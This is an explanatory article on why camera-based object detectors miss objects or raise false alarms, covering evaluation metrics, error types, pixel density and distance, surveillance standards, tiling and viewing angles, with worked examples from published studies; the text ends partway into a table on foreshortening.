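# How camera-based object detectors fail in practice: distance, viewing angle, lighting, occlusion and look-alike objects

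## What does an object detector do, and what counts as a failure?

An object detector is software that finds objects in camera images. For each one, it outputs a box round the object, a class label such as "person" or "forklift", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Current detectors are neural networks. Developers train them on large collections of photographs in which people have drawn and labelled boxes, adjusting the network until its boxes resemble the human ones. A hospital might connect a detector to a ward camera to detect a patient climbing out of bed, and a warehouse might use one to stop a truck when somebody walks behind it.

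A detector fails when it leaves out an object that is present (a miss) or reports one that is not there (a false alarm). Distance, an unfamiliar camera angle, bad light, a curtain in the way or a look-alike such as a coat on a hook is enough to cause a failure, even without an attacker.

### From camera frame to alert

A warehouse camera might deliver frames of 1920 by 1080 pixels in which a distant worker is 90 pixels tall and 30 wide. The lens, exposure and compression have already determined how much detail of the worker the frame contains, and no later step can recover what they lost.

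Next the software shrinks the frame, because detectors run at a fairly small input size. Ultralytics, which develops the widely used YOLO detectors, sets this size to 640 pixels by default. The software keeps the frame's proportions and pads the rest of the 640-pixel square, so the worker is now 30 pixels tall and 10 wide. For RT-DETR, a detector of a different design, Ultralytics stretches the whole frame to fill the square. This makes the worker 53 pixels tall but still 10 wide, much thinner in proportion than in the original frame.

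The first part of the network, the backbone, turns the shrunken image into feature maps, which are grids whose cells each hold a list of numbers describing the patch of image around them. Detectors use several grids at once, a fine one for small objects and coarser ones for large objects. With cells 8, 16 and 32 pixels apart, a 640-pixel square gives 80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20 cells, or 8,400 in all. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, give the same number of candidate boxes for the dense output of Ultralytics' current model. The worker is barely wider than one cell of the finest grid. Jocher and colleagues note that, under a common rule for matching objects to cells in training, an object smaller than a cell may match no cell at all, and then the network learns nothing from it.

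Each candidate gets a box and a score for every class. Most candidates lie on floor or shelving and score close to zero. Detector designs differ in how many candidates they consider. For an image of 640 by 480 pixels, RetinaNet classifies all 163,206 of its candidates, while Faster R-CNN first picks out 1,000 regions likely to contain something and classifies only those (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022, *What's in the Black Box?*).

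The software then discards every box whose score falls below a threshold, which is 0.25 by default in Ultralytics. The score ranks the boxes but is not in itself a probability, so boxes scoring 0.8 are not necessarily right 80% of the time.

Several neighbouring candidates usually produce boxes around the same worker. Non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the next-highest box that remains. This can also delete the box around one of two people standing close together. Some newer detectors work without this step, including those in the DETR family, such as RT-DETR. YOLO26 has a second output that also avoids it, trained to give one box per object and at most 300 per image.

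The remaining boxes go to the site's own software, which might sound an alarm when a "person" box stays inside a marked zone for half a second. That software receives only the boxes, so if the worker has no box, the zone counts as empty.

### Counting right and wrong

To score a detector, people label a set of images by drawing boxes around the objects, and a program compares the detector's boxes with theirs. The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area that they cover. If two boxes are the same size and one is shifted sideways by half its width, they share half a box and cover one and a half, so the IoU is 1/3. The usual pass mark is 0.5, which a box of the right size just reaches when it is shifted sideways by a third of its width.

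Suppose ten people are present, the detector reports nine boxes, and eight of these are correct. There are two misses and one false alarm, and:

- precision, the share of reports that are real people, is 8/9 = 0.89;
- recall, the share of real people that the detector reports, is 8/10 = 0.80;
- the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × 0.89 × 0.80 / (0.89 + 0.80) = 0.84.

None of this includes true negatives, the patches of floor where the detector correctly reported nothing. *VATLD* (2020), a paper on traffic-light detection, describes true negatives as usually irrelevant for evaluation. That is reasonable for comparing detectors, but a camera on site is pointed at those patches much of the time.

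The nine boxes came from one threshold. In an invented but typical set of scores for the same ten people, the correct boxes score 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74, 0.58, 0.41, 0.30 and 0.12, and the wrong boxes score 0.66, 0.18, 0.09 and 0.07. One person has no box.

| Threshold | Boxes reported | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
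| 0.50 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 0.25 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 0.10 | 11 | 2 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 0.05 | 13 | 4 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

Lowering the threshold can only add boxes, so misses fall or stay level while false alarms rise or stay level. The tenth person is missed at every threshold. Precision can rise or fall as the threshold drops, as it does between 0.50 and 0.25. A site that raises the threshold because staff complain about false alarms gets more misses in return. The F1 score is best at 0.10 here, but F1 treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which hardly any site would.

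Average precision (AP) doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is calculated by going down the list from the highest score and noting the precision each time a new person is found. Benchmarks usually replace each of these values with the best precision at that recall or any higher one. The first five people then get 1.00 each, the next three 0.89, the ninth 0.82, and the person without a box 0, which gives an average of 0.85.

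Most detector papers report results on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 classes of object. Its main score averages AP over all classes and over ten IoU pass marks from 0.50 to 0.95. It also has separate scores by object size, where small means an area below 32 × 32 pixels and large means one above 96 × 96 (*Object Detection Approaches to Identifying Hand Images with High Forensic Values*, 2024). The YOLO26 models score between 40.9 and 57.5. In *RF-DETR* (2025), Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues report 60.1 for their largest model, which they believe is the first real-time detector to score above 60. The same model scores 78.5 at the single pass mark of 0.50.

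None of these figures is a percentage of objects found. AP is meant for comparing algorithms, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says it gives relatively limited information about how well one configuration performs. One reason is that the benchmark and the deployed detector can use different confidence thresholds. In the settings that DagsHub hosts for an older Ultralytics release, validation keeps every box scoring above 0.001, while prediction by default discards every box scoring below 0.25. An object detected with a score of 0.05 therefore counts toward the benchmark result, but a warehouse using the default prediction setting would miss it.

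### Kinds of error

Precision and recall lump together errors that have different consequences on site. The most common way to separate them comes from Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, a toolkit that sorts errors by how far a box overlaps a real object:

- a silent miss, where an object has no box that could pass for an attempt at it;
- a wrong class, where the box fits (IoU of at least 0.5) but the label is wrong;
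- a badly placed box, where the label is right but the IoU lies between 0.1 and 0.5;
- a duplicate, where a higher-scoring box has already claimed the object;
- a report on background, where the box overlaps no object by more than 0.1.

TIDE has a sixth error type for boxes with both a wrong class and a poor position. *Are All Marine Species Created Equal?* (2025) notes that a box with a wrong class or a bad position counts as two errors, a false alarm for the box and a miss for the object it should have matched.

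The harm an error causes depends on how the detector is used. If it labels a person as a chair, an alarm meant to detect people won't go off. A loose box around someone lying on the floor will probably still trigger a fall alarm, but it could cause serious errors in a system that uses the edge of the box to estimate the distance between a worker and a machine. Silent misses are the hardest failures to guard against, because the detector outputs no box to inspect. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) proposes a method that estimates how likely each box is to be wrong, so it can't cover silent misses.

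Sorting errors by type also works when the usual AP calculation doesn't. General vision-language models (chatbots that accept images) can draw boxes when asked, but they don't give each box the confidence score that AP needs. *Evaluating Large Vision-language Models for Surgical Tool Detection* (2026) found the usual AP calculation inapplicable for this reason and counted TIDE errors instead.

### How researchers learned to take errors apart

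This kind of analysis goes back to 2012, when *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors*, by Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai, examined two leading families of detectors. Both relied on hand-designed image features, such as the direction of edges. Neural networks have since replaced them, so the paper's numbers are out of date, but its method is still useful, and so is one conclusion that is easy to misread.

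The test images came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of roughly 10,000 photographs from the website Flickr with 20 classes. For seven of the classes, one of the researchers labelled every object by hand with its degree of occlusion (how much of it something else hides), on a scale of four levels, and with the sides and parts in view. They also grouped objects by size. Then they wanted to compare scores between groups, heavily occluded aeroplanes against unobstructed ones for example, and ran into a difficulty with precision. Written out, it is

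precision = R × N / (R × N + F)

where R is recall, N the number of real objects and F the number of false alarms. If N changes, precision changes, even when the detector behaves exactly as before. Their remedy was to put the same fixed N into the formula for every group.

Precision also depends on how often people appear in the images. For example, a detector might have a recall of 0.8 and raise 50 false alarms per 1,000 images. On a test set of 1,000 images containing 500 people, its precision is 400/450, or 0.89. In a corridor where only five people appear in 1,000 images, its precision drops to 4/54, or 0.07. More than nine in ten alarms are now false, even though the detector's recall and rate of false alarms per image haven't changed.

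Occlusion made individual objects much harder to detect. For aeroplanes, one detector's normalised score fell from 0.49 in full view to 0.23 with slight occlusion, 0.08 with moderate and 0.00 with heavy. Yet Hoiem and colleagues concluded that a detector which handled occluded objects as well as unoccluded ones would gain at most 0.05 AP, compared with about 0.17 for better handling of small objects. Heavy occlusion had little effect on the overall score because it was rare in the photographs.

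This result for Flickr photos is a poor guide to a hospital ward, because the effect of occlusion on overall recall depends on how many people are hidden. Suppose a detector finds 90% of people in full view and 30% of people who are mostly hidden. If one person in twenty is mostly hidden, overall recall is 0.87, and detecting hidden people as well as visible ones would add 0.03. If half the people are mostly hidden behind bed rails, curtains or racking, recall is 0.60 and the same improvement would add 0.30. The researchers were also surprised to find that occlusion lowered an object's expected score without making it more likely to go undetected altogether. But they counted an object as undetected only if the detector missed it at a very permissive setting, with about 1.5 false alarms per image. No site would tolerate that many, and at the stricter threshold needed in practice, a lower score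 can easily mean a miss.

They also sorted false alarms into badly placed boxes and confusion with similar classes, other labelled objects, or background. When detecting animals, one detector mistook a different animal for the target in 51% of its most confident false alarms, and the other did so in 63%. Removing every background error would have raised AP for animals by only 0.02.

Bolya and colleagues extended the approach to neural networks with TIDE, which measures how much each type of error lowers AP. It corrects all errors of one type, leaves the rest alone, and recalculates AP to find the gain. Earlier tools corrected the types one after another, which made the later types look far more important than they were. For Mask R-CNN, a standard detector of the period, on COCO at an IoU threshold of 0.5, missed objects lowered AP by 7.0 points, badly placed boxes by 6.2, background reported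 as objects by 4.1, wrong classes by 3.3 and duplicates by 0.2.

The AP lost to each type of error depends on the pass mark. Raising it to 0.9 cuts AP from 61.7 to 12.0 and increases the loss from badly placed boxes to 55.1 points, while the loss from silent misses falls slightly. The COCO headline score includes these strict pass marks, so a new detector can score higher just by drawing tighter boxes around objects the old one also found, which makes little difference for most alarms.

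Some apparent detector errors are due to labelling problems. Of the 100 most confident detections that Mask R-CNN made on COCO where the labels showed only background, 50 were counted as errors because of faulty or ambiguous labels, often because nobody had labelled an object that was there. Anyone who tests a detector on site should check confident "false alarms" before counting them.

Developers still use the toolkit. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) applies it to a recent YOLO variant on drone footage, where objects are tiny. Even after changes to the detector aimed at small objects, silent misses lower its score by 10.2 points and background reports lower it by 6.4.

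### Where a miss arises inside the detector

TIDE uses only a detector's output. Miller and colleagues instead traced each object missed by two detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, through the pipeline to the step where the detector lost it. They counted an object as missed if no box of the right class reached both a score of 0.3 and an IoU of 0.5. By that standard, Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of the objects in the COCO test images and RetinaNet missed 32.7%.

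| What went wrong | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| No candidate box covered the object | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| A good candidate box was moved off the object | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| The classifier scored the object as background | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| The classifier preferred another class | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Suppression deleted the well-placed box in favour of a worse one with a higher score | 7.1% | 6.6% |

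The last three rows are all errors in the classifier's scores, and together they account for 77.5% and 94% of the misses. So in a typical miss, the detector drew a box around the object but scored it too low. Even the errors that TIDE labels as bad placement mostly traced back to the classifier. This explains why the threshold affects misses so much. Some of the missed objects score just below it, so lowering it would recover them, along with anything else that scores about the same. Using a larger backbone barely changed each row's share of the misses.

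Both detectors are older designs, so the exact percentages probably do not apply to a detector bought today. Miller and colleagues left newer detectors, including transformer-based ones like RT-DETR, to future work.

### Why a good benchmark score does not transfer

People taking photographs point the camera at the subject, step closer if it looks small, and usually hold the camera at about eye level. Benchmarks consist largely of such pictures, and detectors learn from them. But a fixed camera is mounted under a ceiling or over a door and records whatever passes, at any size and angle, day and night. As early as 2012, Hoiem and colleagues found that one of their detectors was almost twice as accurate on aeroplanes seen from the side as on aeroplanes in general.

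The effect of the images is clearest when the detector stays the same. In *Why Object Detectors Fail*, Miller, Goode and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet on COCO and ran them on five sets of images, using only classes the detectors had been trained to detect.

| Test images | Missed by Faster R-CNN | Missed by RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC (consumer photographs) | 11.5% | 12.1% |
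| ExDark (internet photographs in low light) | 28.5% | 30.3% |
| COCO (everyday photographs) | 28.8% | 32.7% |
| COD10K (camouflaged animals and people) | 37.5% | 38.5% |
| ObjectNet (household objects at random angles and in random places) | 52.7% | 45.4% |

The miss rate of Faster R-CNN varies more than fourfold in the table. Part of that variation comes from the mix of classes and sizes, so the table does not isolate the effect of angle or light. The ObjectNet result is still striking, because its objects are prominent in the picture and should be easy to detect, but they lie on unusual surfaces and face unusual ways. Gaps in the training data are a plausible explanation, but the study cannot prove it because it changed the test images and kept the training set fixed. Miller and colleagues suspect that unusual views were also scarce in training in a similar case. When a person turned books,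 bottles and cups in front of a robot's camera, the COCO-trained detectors missed 37.5% and 48.5% of them, mostly by assigning them to the wrong class.

The same gap appears in comparisons of recent models. Robinson and colleagues argue that developers have tuned detectors to COCO in ways that hurt real-world performance. They compared models on 100 smaller datasets from varied fields, training each model further on each dataset before testing it. The medium version of the detector D-FINE scores 55.0 on COCO and RT-DETR scores 49.0, but on the 100 datasets D-FINE leads by only one point, and at the 0.5 pass mark it falls slightly behind. The medium YOLO11 model beats the smallest by 11 points on COCO but by only 1.5 on the 100 datasets. Most of these researchers work for Roboflow and were presenting a rival product, which is a reason for some caution, but the results suggest that a buyer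 who pays for a higher COCO score may see very little improvement on site.

Training on images from the place of use seems to help, within limits. Miller and colleagues used detectors trained on about 28,000 images collected by a team competing in a robot competition in tunnels and caves. These detectors missed 17.2% and 16.5% of the objects, fewer than the COCO-trained detectors missed on COCO, though the comparison is loose because the objects were different. Confusion between classes almost disappeared, and between 82.8% and 94.6% of the remaining misses were objects that the classifier scored as background.

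## How far away can an object be before the detector misses it?

Whether a detector misses an object depends on how large the object is in the image it receives. That size depends on the distance, the lens and how much the software shrinks the image, so there is no single cutoff distance. The useful measure is pixels on target, the number of image pixels the object spans, which anyone can calculate from the camera's data sheet.

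### Calculating pixels on target

Suppose a camera's lens takes in a horizontal angle θ. At distance d, the line straight ahead and the line to the edge of the view form a right triangle with an angle of θ/2 at the camera. Half the visible width is therefore d × tan(θ/2), and the whole width is twice that. The camera spreads its N pixels across this width, so an object of width w spans

p = N × w / (2 × d × tan(θ/2))

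pixels. Take a full HD camera, 1920 pixels across, with a 90-degree lens. The tangent of 45 degrees is 1, so at 10 m the frame covers 20 m of the scene and each metre gets 96 pixels. An object 20 cm wide spans 19 pixels. After the software shrinks the frame to 640 pixels wide, it spans 6.

| Distance | Pixels per metre at the camera | Pixels per metre after shrinking | 20 cm object after shrinking | Standing person after shrinking (1.7 m by 0.5 m) |
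|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 192 | 64 | 13 pixels | 109 × 32 pixels |
| 10 m | 96 | 32 | 6 pixels | 54 × 16 pixels |
| 20 m | 48 | 16 | 3 pixels | 27 × 8 pixels |
| 40 m | 24 | 8 | 2 pixels | 14 × 4 pixels |

Doubling the distance halves both the height and the width, so the object keeps only a quarter of its pixels.

If the software shrinks every frame to 640 pixels, N is effectively 640 whatever the camera's resolution. A 4K camera with the same lens still leaves the 20 cm object with 6 pixels, though they may be slightly cleaner. Sharper cameras therefore add very little range if the detector's input size stays the same.

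The formula assumes that the object's measured side is square to the camera. If that side is turned to point toward the camera, it spans fewer pixels. The formula also takes d as the distance straight ahead of the camera and ignores lens distortion. Very wide lenses squeeze the edges of the picture, so objects there span fewer pixels than the formula predicts.

### Why so few pixels defeat the network

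The finest cells are 8 pixels apart, so a 6-pixel object doesn't fill one, and the numbers that describe the object also describe the floor around it. Small size also hampers training, because under the matching rule mentioned earlier, an object trains only the cells whose centres lie inside its box. A randomly placed square box 6.4 pixels wide contains a cell centre with probability (6.4/8)², or 0.64. In about a third of positions, then, the network learns nothing from the object, and at half that width the share rises to 84%. Jocher and colleagues changed the rule for YOLO26 so that even tiny objects always train some cells.

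Shrinking an image also destroys detail, because a threefold reduction in width and height merges nine camera pixels into one. In *Detection and Classification of Industrial Signal Lights for Factory Floors*, Nilsson, Jakobsen and Alonso-Fernandez (2020) trained a network to tell which lamps were lit on the signal towers that show whether a machine is running, then tested it on smaller and smaller pictures of the towers. Its accuracy dropped abruptly, from about 97% at 7 × 13 pixels to about 57% at 3 × 6, where the colours start to blend. The network did not have to find the light first, so a detector, which does, could plausibly fail at larger sizes.

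A picture can also contain less detail than its pixel count suggests. When Nilsson and colleagues blurred the images moderately, as a badly focused lens would, accuracy on lights of 20 × 45 pixels fell to about 84%, lower than for sharp lights about a third as wide.

Small objects are also harder to box accurately. The usual IoU threshold of 0.5 allows a sideways error of 33 pixels on a 100-pixel object but only 2 pixels on a 6-pixel one, or just over 1 pixel if the box is off both sideways and vertically. The person who drew the reference box could easily have been off by that much. Some of the low scores for small objects therefore come from how the test measures accuracy, and wouldn't matter to an alarm that needs only a rough box.

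Finally, detectors get little training on small objects. *Slicing Aided Hyper Inference and Fine-tuning for Small Object Detection* (Akyon, Altinuc and Temizel, 2022) describes the common training sets as mostly low-resolution pictures, around 640 by 480 pixels, in which objects cover 60% of the image height on average. A person standing 2.5 m from the camera in the example would fill that much of the height.

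### Why small detections flicker

A detector often finds a distant object in one frame, misses it in the next and then finds it again, although the only change in the scene is that the object has moved by a pixel or two. The shrinking step partly explains this. For example, a bright stripe on a dark floor might be 3 pixels wide in the camera image. If the stripe exactly covers one pixel of the shrunken image, that pixel is fully bright. If the stripe moves by 1.5 camera pixels, its light is split between two pixels, and each is half as bright. This effect barely changes a large object because it alters only the edges, but edges make up most of a small object.

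The 8-pixel grid has a similar effect. As a small object moves, the cell that best covers it changes, and sometimes no cell centre falls inside it at all. The object's confidence score might then drop from 0.27 to 0.23, below a threshold of 0.25. If the site's software sounds an alarm only after a box has stayed in a zone for half a second, one missing frame may restart the count. Requiring a box in most of the last few frames, rather than all of them, makes the alarm less sensitive to such gaps.

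Even when a detector still finds a distant object, a small shift in its box can cause a large error in the object's estimated position. In *Thermal Imaging Detection System*, Drahanský, Charvát and colleagues (2023) mapped visitors in the halls of the National Museum in Prague with small thermal cameras of 160 by 120 pixels. They calculated each visitor's place on the floor plan from the detector's box. About 16 m from the camera, a shift of one pixel could move a visitor by 1 m on the plan, and the map had gaps at places that no pixel corresponded to.

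The error in locating an object on the floor grows with the square of its distance. If the 90-degree camera in the example hangs 3 m above the floor and points horizontally, one pixel of the shrunken image corresponds to about 7 cm of floor at 8 m and 27 cm at 16 m. This error matters wherever software uses the bottom of a box to decide whether someone is inside a marked zone.

### How large is the effect?

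In the example, after the image is shrunk, a standing person counts as small by COCO's definition (below 32 × 32 pixels) beyond about 9 m, and a 20 cm object beyond 2 m.

Akyon and colleagues used the same kind of size groups to score three detectors on VisDrone, a set of drone photographs of streets with ten classes of people and vehicles. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, TOOD had an AP of 50.0 for large objects, 44.1 for medium ones and 18.1 for small ones. FCOS scored 45.1 for large objects and 14.2 for small ones, and VFNet scored 47.5 and 16.8. Most of the drop was between medium and small objects. These detectors are several years old, and drone photographs are crowded and taken from above, so size may not account for the whole gap.

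Newer detectors haven't removed the problem. Becker, Bayer and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sliced Inference Pay Off?*, trained eight YOLO models from four generations on VisDrone and tested them at different input sizes. With an input of 1280 pixels, the small version of YOLOv10 scored 33.7 AP and the small version of YOLO26, several generations newer, scored 33.6 (AP here also averages over the stricter pass marks). Raising the input to 2048 pixels lifted the scores to 38.5 and 38.4, a gain of almost five points for each. The newer model did no better on this dataset, despite its special treatment of tiny objects.

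In *Performance Limiting Factors of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues (2022) examined six networks on computer-generated street scenes and five of them on real ones. They compared recall with 21 properties of the pedestrian or the image, and judged that nine limited performance, including distance and the height of the pedestrian's bounding box. They included only pedestrians within 50 m, because the many farther away would have masked the other effects.

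Bayzidi and colleagues also checked whether recall simply followed how often each distance occurred in the data. They concluded, partly from looking at graphs, that it did not, so a shortage of distant examples in training is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The network with the smallest input, 300 by 300 pixels, had an AP of 0.44 on the real scenes, while the others scored 0.80 or more. That network was also much smaller and faster, so its input size can't fully explain the difference.

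Their graphs show distance on a normalised scale, but even a curve in metres would hold only for one lens and one input size. A more useful measure is the pixel size at which a detector becomes unreliable, which can then be converted to metres. If tests showed that a detector reliably found people only when they were at least 40 pixels tall after shrinking, the example camera would cover a person 1.7 m tall out to 320 × 1.7 / 40 = 13.6 m.

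### What the surveillance standard recommends

Installers of security cameras already plan in pixels per metre. Their main reference is IEC 62676-4, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The October 2025 edition, *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications*, replaces the six pixel densities of the 2014 edition with seven. *From DORI to Visual Performance in IEC 62676-4:2025*, by the camera manufacturer Axis, lists their names, and *New Standard for Video Surveillance*, by the camera-planning software maker JVSG, describes what each one is for. The last two columns of the table apply the new densities to the example camera.

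| Category | Pixels per metre | What a viewer can do | Greatest distance | Height of a 1.7 m person after shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overview | 20 | Notice moving objects far away | 48 m | 11 pixels |
| Outline | 40 | See an object's outline and direction | 24 m | 23 pixels |
| Discern | 80 | Make out people, vehicles or animals moving | 12 m | 45 pixels |
| Perceive | 125 | Follow people's movements | 7.7 m | 71 pixels |
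| Characterize | 250 | Judge gait, behaviour and type of vehicle | 3.8 m | 142 pixels |
| Validate | 500 | Confirm a known person, read a number plate | 1.9 m | 283 pixels |
| Scrutinize | 1,500 | Identify a person with high certainty | 0.6 m | Does not fit in the frame |

These densities apply to the camera's original image, but a detector usually works on a shrunken copy. A person at the "overview" density is 34 pixels tall and 10 wide in the original, but 11 tall and 3 wide in a 640-pixel image, where the person's width is less than half a cell. The detector also usually processes one frame at a time, while a guard at a screen can enlarge the picture, replay it and watch how something moves.

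Michael Meissner, who led the standard's revision, writes in Euro Security's *New release of IEC 62676-4* (2025) that 20 pixels per metre is enough for many kinds of video analytics to raise an alarm on distant moving objects, for example when guarding a perimeter or a border. Software that looks for any movement along an empty fence can work with a few pixels, but a detector that has to tell a person from a trolley in a single frame needs more.

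How much more is needed depends on the detector, and COCO's small-object limit, below which detectors do worst, is only a rough guide. When full HD frames are shrunk to 640 pixels wide, a standing person exceeds that limit at about 104 pixels per metre in the original image, between "discern" and "perceive". A 20 cm object, such as a small box or a dropped tool, needs 480 pixels per metre, which is nearly the density the standard recommends for confirming the identity of a known person.

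A camera plan that meets the standard therefore won't necessarily produce pictures that a detector can use. Older plans need particular care because the lowest density in the 2014 edition was 12.5 pixels per metre, which leaves a person only 7 pixels tall after the picture is shrunk. That edition also treated 250 pixels per metre as enough to identify someone. According to Meissner, that figure came from the analogue era, when the committee assumed that viewers could clearly identify a person who filled the height of a television screen.

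### A longer lens or a larger input

A longer lens concentrates the camera's pixels on a narrower part of the scene. Narrowing the field of view from 90 to 45 degrees multiplies the pixel density by 2.4 (tan 45° / tan 22.5°). At 10 m, the 20 cm object then spans 15 pixels in the shrunken image instead of 6. But the frame covers a width of only 8.3 m instead of 20 m, so a longer lens suits a long aisle or a corridor better than an open floor.

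A larger detector input keeps the full view but takes more computation, because doubling the width and height gives the network four times as many pixels to process. Enlarging the input can still be a better use of computing power than enlarging the network. Becker and colleagues ran the small YOLOv10 at 2048 pixels and the medium one at 1280, which took almost the same amount of computation, and the small network scored 1.7 points higher on the validation images.

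Their result also helps separate two causes of failure, too little detail from the camera and too few of the network's cells covering each object. A typical VisDrone image is only about 1360 pixels wide, so going from 1280 to 2048 pixels mostly enlarges the picture without adding detail from the camera. All seven models they could train at the larger size still improved, by 3.8 to 5.3 points. For these images, much of the trouble was evidently that objects covered too few cells, which a site can fix without buying new cameras.

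The improvement eventually levels off. The small YOLOv10 gained about one more point at 2560 pixels and almost nothing at 3072. Memory can run out before that, because training needs far more of it than running the detector does. Becker and colleagues could not train one of their eight models at 2048 pixels.

### Cutting the image into tiles

Tiling divides the frame into overlapping pieces and runs the detector on each one, so objects keep their size and the network doesn't have to process a huge image at once. Akyon and colleagues introduced the best-known method, SAHI (Slicing Aided Hyper Inference). It enlarges each tile to the detector's input size, runs the detector, maps the boxes back to the full frame and merges duplicates with non-maximum suppression. The user can add a pass over the whole image to detect large objects.

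For TOOD on VisDrone, at an IoU pass mark of 0.5, they measured these AP values:

| Method | All objects | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image only | 29.4 | 18.1 | 44.1 | 50.0 |
| Tiles only | 32.5 | 22.8 | 45.2 | 43.6 |
| Tiles and whole image | 34.7 | 23.8 | 48.9 | 50.3 |
| Tiles and whole image, with tiles also used in training | 43.5 | 31.7 | 59.8 | 65.4 |

Without new training, tiling adds 5.3 points for TOOD, 5.1 for VFNet and 5.2 for FCOS. (The paper's abstract gives 6.8 for FCOS, which doesn't match its results table.) Training on tiles helped more than tiling alone. TOOD got worse at detecting large objects when it was run on tiles but not on the whole image, because a tile may contain only part of an object.

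Running time increases in proportion to the number of tiles. Covering a full HD frame with 640-pixel tiles that overlap by a quarter takes eight tiles, and running the detector on the whole image as well brings the total to nine passes. A detector that handled 27 frames per second would then handle three. On a moving truck, that delay uses up part of the stopping distance. With a fixed camera, the distant part of the floor always occupies the same strip of the picture, so a site can save time by tiling only that strip.

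Tile edges also create errors. When an edge cuts through an object, the detector may draw one box around the visible piece in one tile and another around the whole object in the next. If the piece makes up 41% of the object, the two boxes have an IoU of 0.41, so non-maximum suppression with a limit of 0.5 keeps both, and the site's software counts two objects. Dividing the shared area by the area of the smaller box, instead of by the union of the two, removes such fragments but can also delete boxes around separate objects in a crowd. An object larger than the overlap between tiles may not fit inside any tile.

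Becker and colleagues argue that tiling looks better than it is because reports usually compare it with a single pass over the whole image at low resolution. On VisDrone, standard SAHI tiling scored lower than a single pass at 1280 pixels for every model, for example 31.0 against 33.6 for the small YOLO26. Adding tiles to the 1280-pixel pass raised that model's score to 35.0, but a single pass at 2048 pixels reached 38.4. They trained each detector at the size they tested, but they also cite a separate study of person detection that reached a similar conclusion with a detector trained at 640 pixels and run at up to 1536.

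The result changed for DOTA, a set of aerial images several thousand pixels wide, where training on a single pass at full resolution needed too much memory. Tiles beat the best single pass by 4.3 to 5.6 points. Their predictions were merged with a new method that combines the network's raw outputs from all passes before selecting boxes and gives little weight to predictions near a tile's edge.

For a full HD camera, a larger input is probably a better first choice than tiling. A single pass at 1920 pixels, padded to a square, processes as many pixels as the nine passes above and has no seams between tiles. Tiling makes more sense with 4K cameras, where a full-size input would take 36 times the computation of a 640-pixel one.

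Nilsson and colleagues used tiling to detect signal lights on a factory floor. Their detector took an input 416 pixels wide, and the narrowest lights were 25 pixels wide in a frame 2560 pixels wide. Shrinking the whole frame to fit would have left those lights 4 pixels wide. Instead, they reduced the frame to 1248 by 832 pixels and cut it into six tiles, which left the lights 12 pixels wide. The detector found 25,387 of 25,600 lights (99.2%), with two false alarms, and took 0.4 seconds per frame on a consumer graphics card. But the lights never moved, and the training and test frames came from the same 95 minutes of video, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work in a different factory or on objects that can appear anywhere.

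### More cameras

Adding cameras shortens the distance each one has to cover. Two cameras facing each other from opposite ends of a 40 m hall cut the greatest distance from 40 m to 20 m, which doubles the number of pixels across the farthest targets. The site has to pay for installation, network capacity and computing for another video stream, and each camera adds its own false alarms.

The extra camera also has to keep working. At the museum in Prague, Drahanský and colleagues installed a third camera at the far side of the hall, which would have filled the gaps in their map. It went offline soon afterwards, and they couldn't get it working again before the exhibition closed. A site that relies on overlapping views needs an alert when a camera fails, because the others will keep reporting as usual while objects at the far end of the hall again cover too few pixels to detect.

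### When an object is too close

An object can also be too near. At distance d, the example frame covers a height of 1.125 × d, so a person 1.7 m tall fits only from about 1.5 m away. Any closer, the camera records only a torso or a patch of clothing. This can happen with a camera on a truck, over a narrow door or beside a bed. The detector may then miss the person, because training photographs usually show more of the body and a patch of plain jacket has few edges to recognise.

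Bayzidi and colleagues did not find that pedestrians were harder to detect when the edge of the image cut them off. But they recorded only whether a person was cut off, not how much of the person remained in the image. They also used street scenes, not images completely filled by someone's back, so their finding is weak evidence that detectors work at very short range.

Some detectors also have a built-in limit on box size. Jocher and colleagues describe a component, common in YOLO models since YOLOv8, that can place each side of a box at most 15 cells from the point where the prediction starts. The coarsest cells are 32 pixels apart, so each side can be at most 480 pixels from that point, and no box can be taller than 960 pixels. This doesn't matter at an input of 640 pixels. But if a site raises the input to 1920 pixels to find distant people, someone closer than about 1.7 m to the camera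 is taller than the largest possible box. YOLO26 removes this component and, with it, the limit.

Tiling causes the same problem at greater distances, because a person who fits in the full frame can be too large to fit in one tile. Also running the detector on the whole image guards against this. For people too close even for the full frame, a site needs a second camera with a wider lens or a different position, or a sensor that detects that something is there without having to recognise it as a person.

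## Why does the same object go undetected from another angle?

An object can cover plenty of pixels and still go undetected because the detector was trained on pictures taken from other angles. The camera may hang somewhere unusual, such as a ceiling. The object may be turned or posed oddly, like a chair on its side or a worker on one knee. A very wide lens can also bend or tilt objects in the picture. These causes need different fixes. For example, moving the camera changes the viewpoint but not the worker's pose.

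### How a sloping view flattens objects

An image shows only the part of a length that lies at right angles to the line from the camera to the object, an effect called foreshortening. If that line slopes down at an angle α to the floor, an upright object appears at cos α times its full height, and a flat object on the floor appears at sin α times its full depth (its extent away from the camera). Width across the view doesn't change.

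For a camera 3 m above the floor, it works out as follows:

| Distance along the floor | Angle α | Height kept by an upright object | Depth kept by a flat object | Apparent depth of a 30 cm patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
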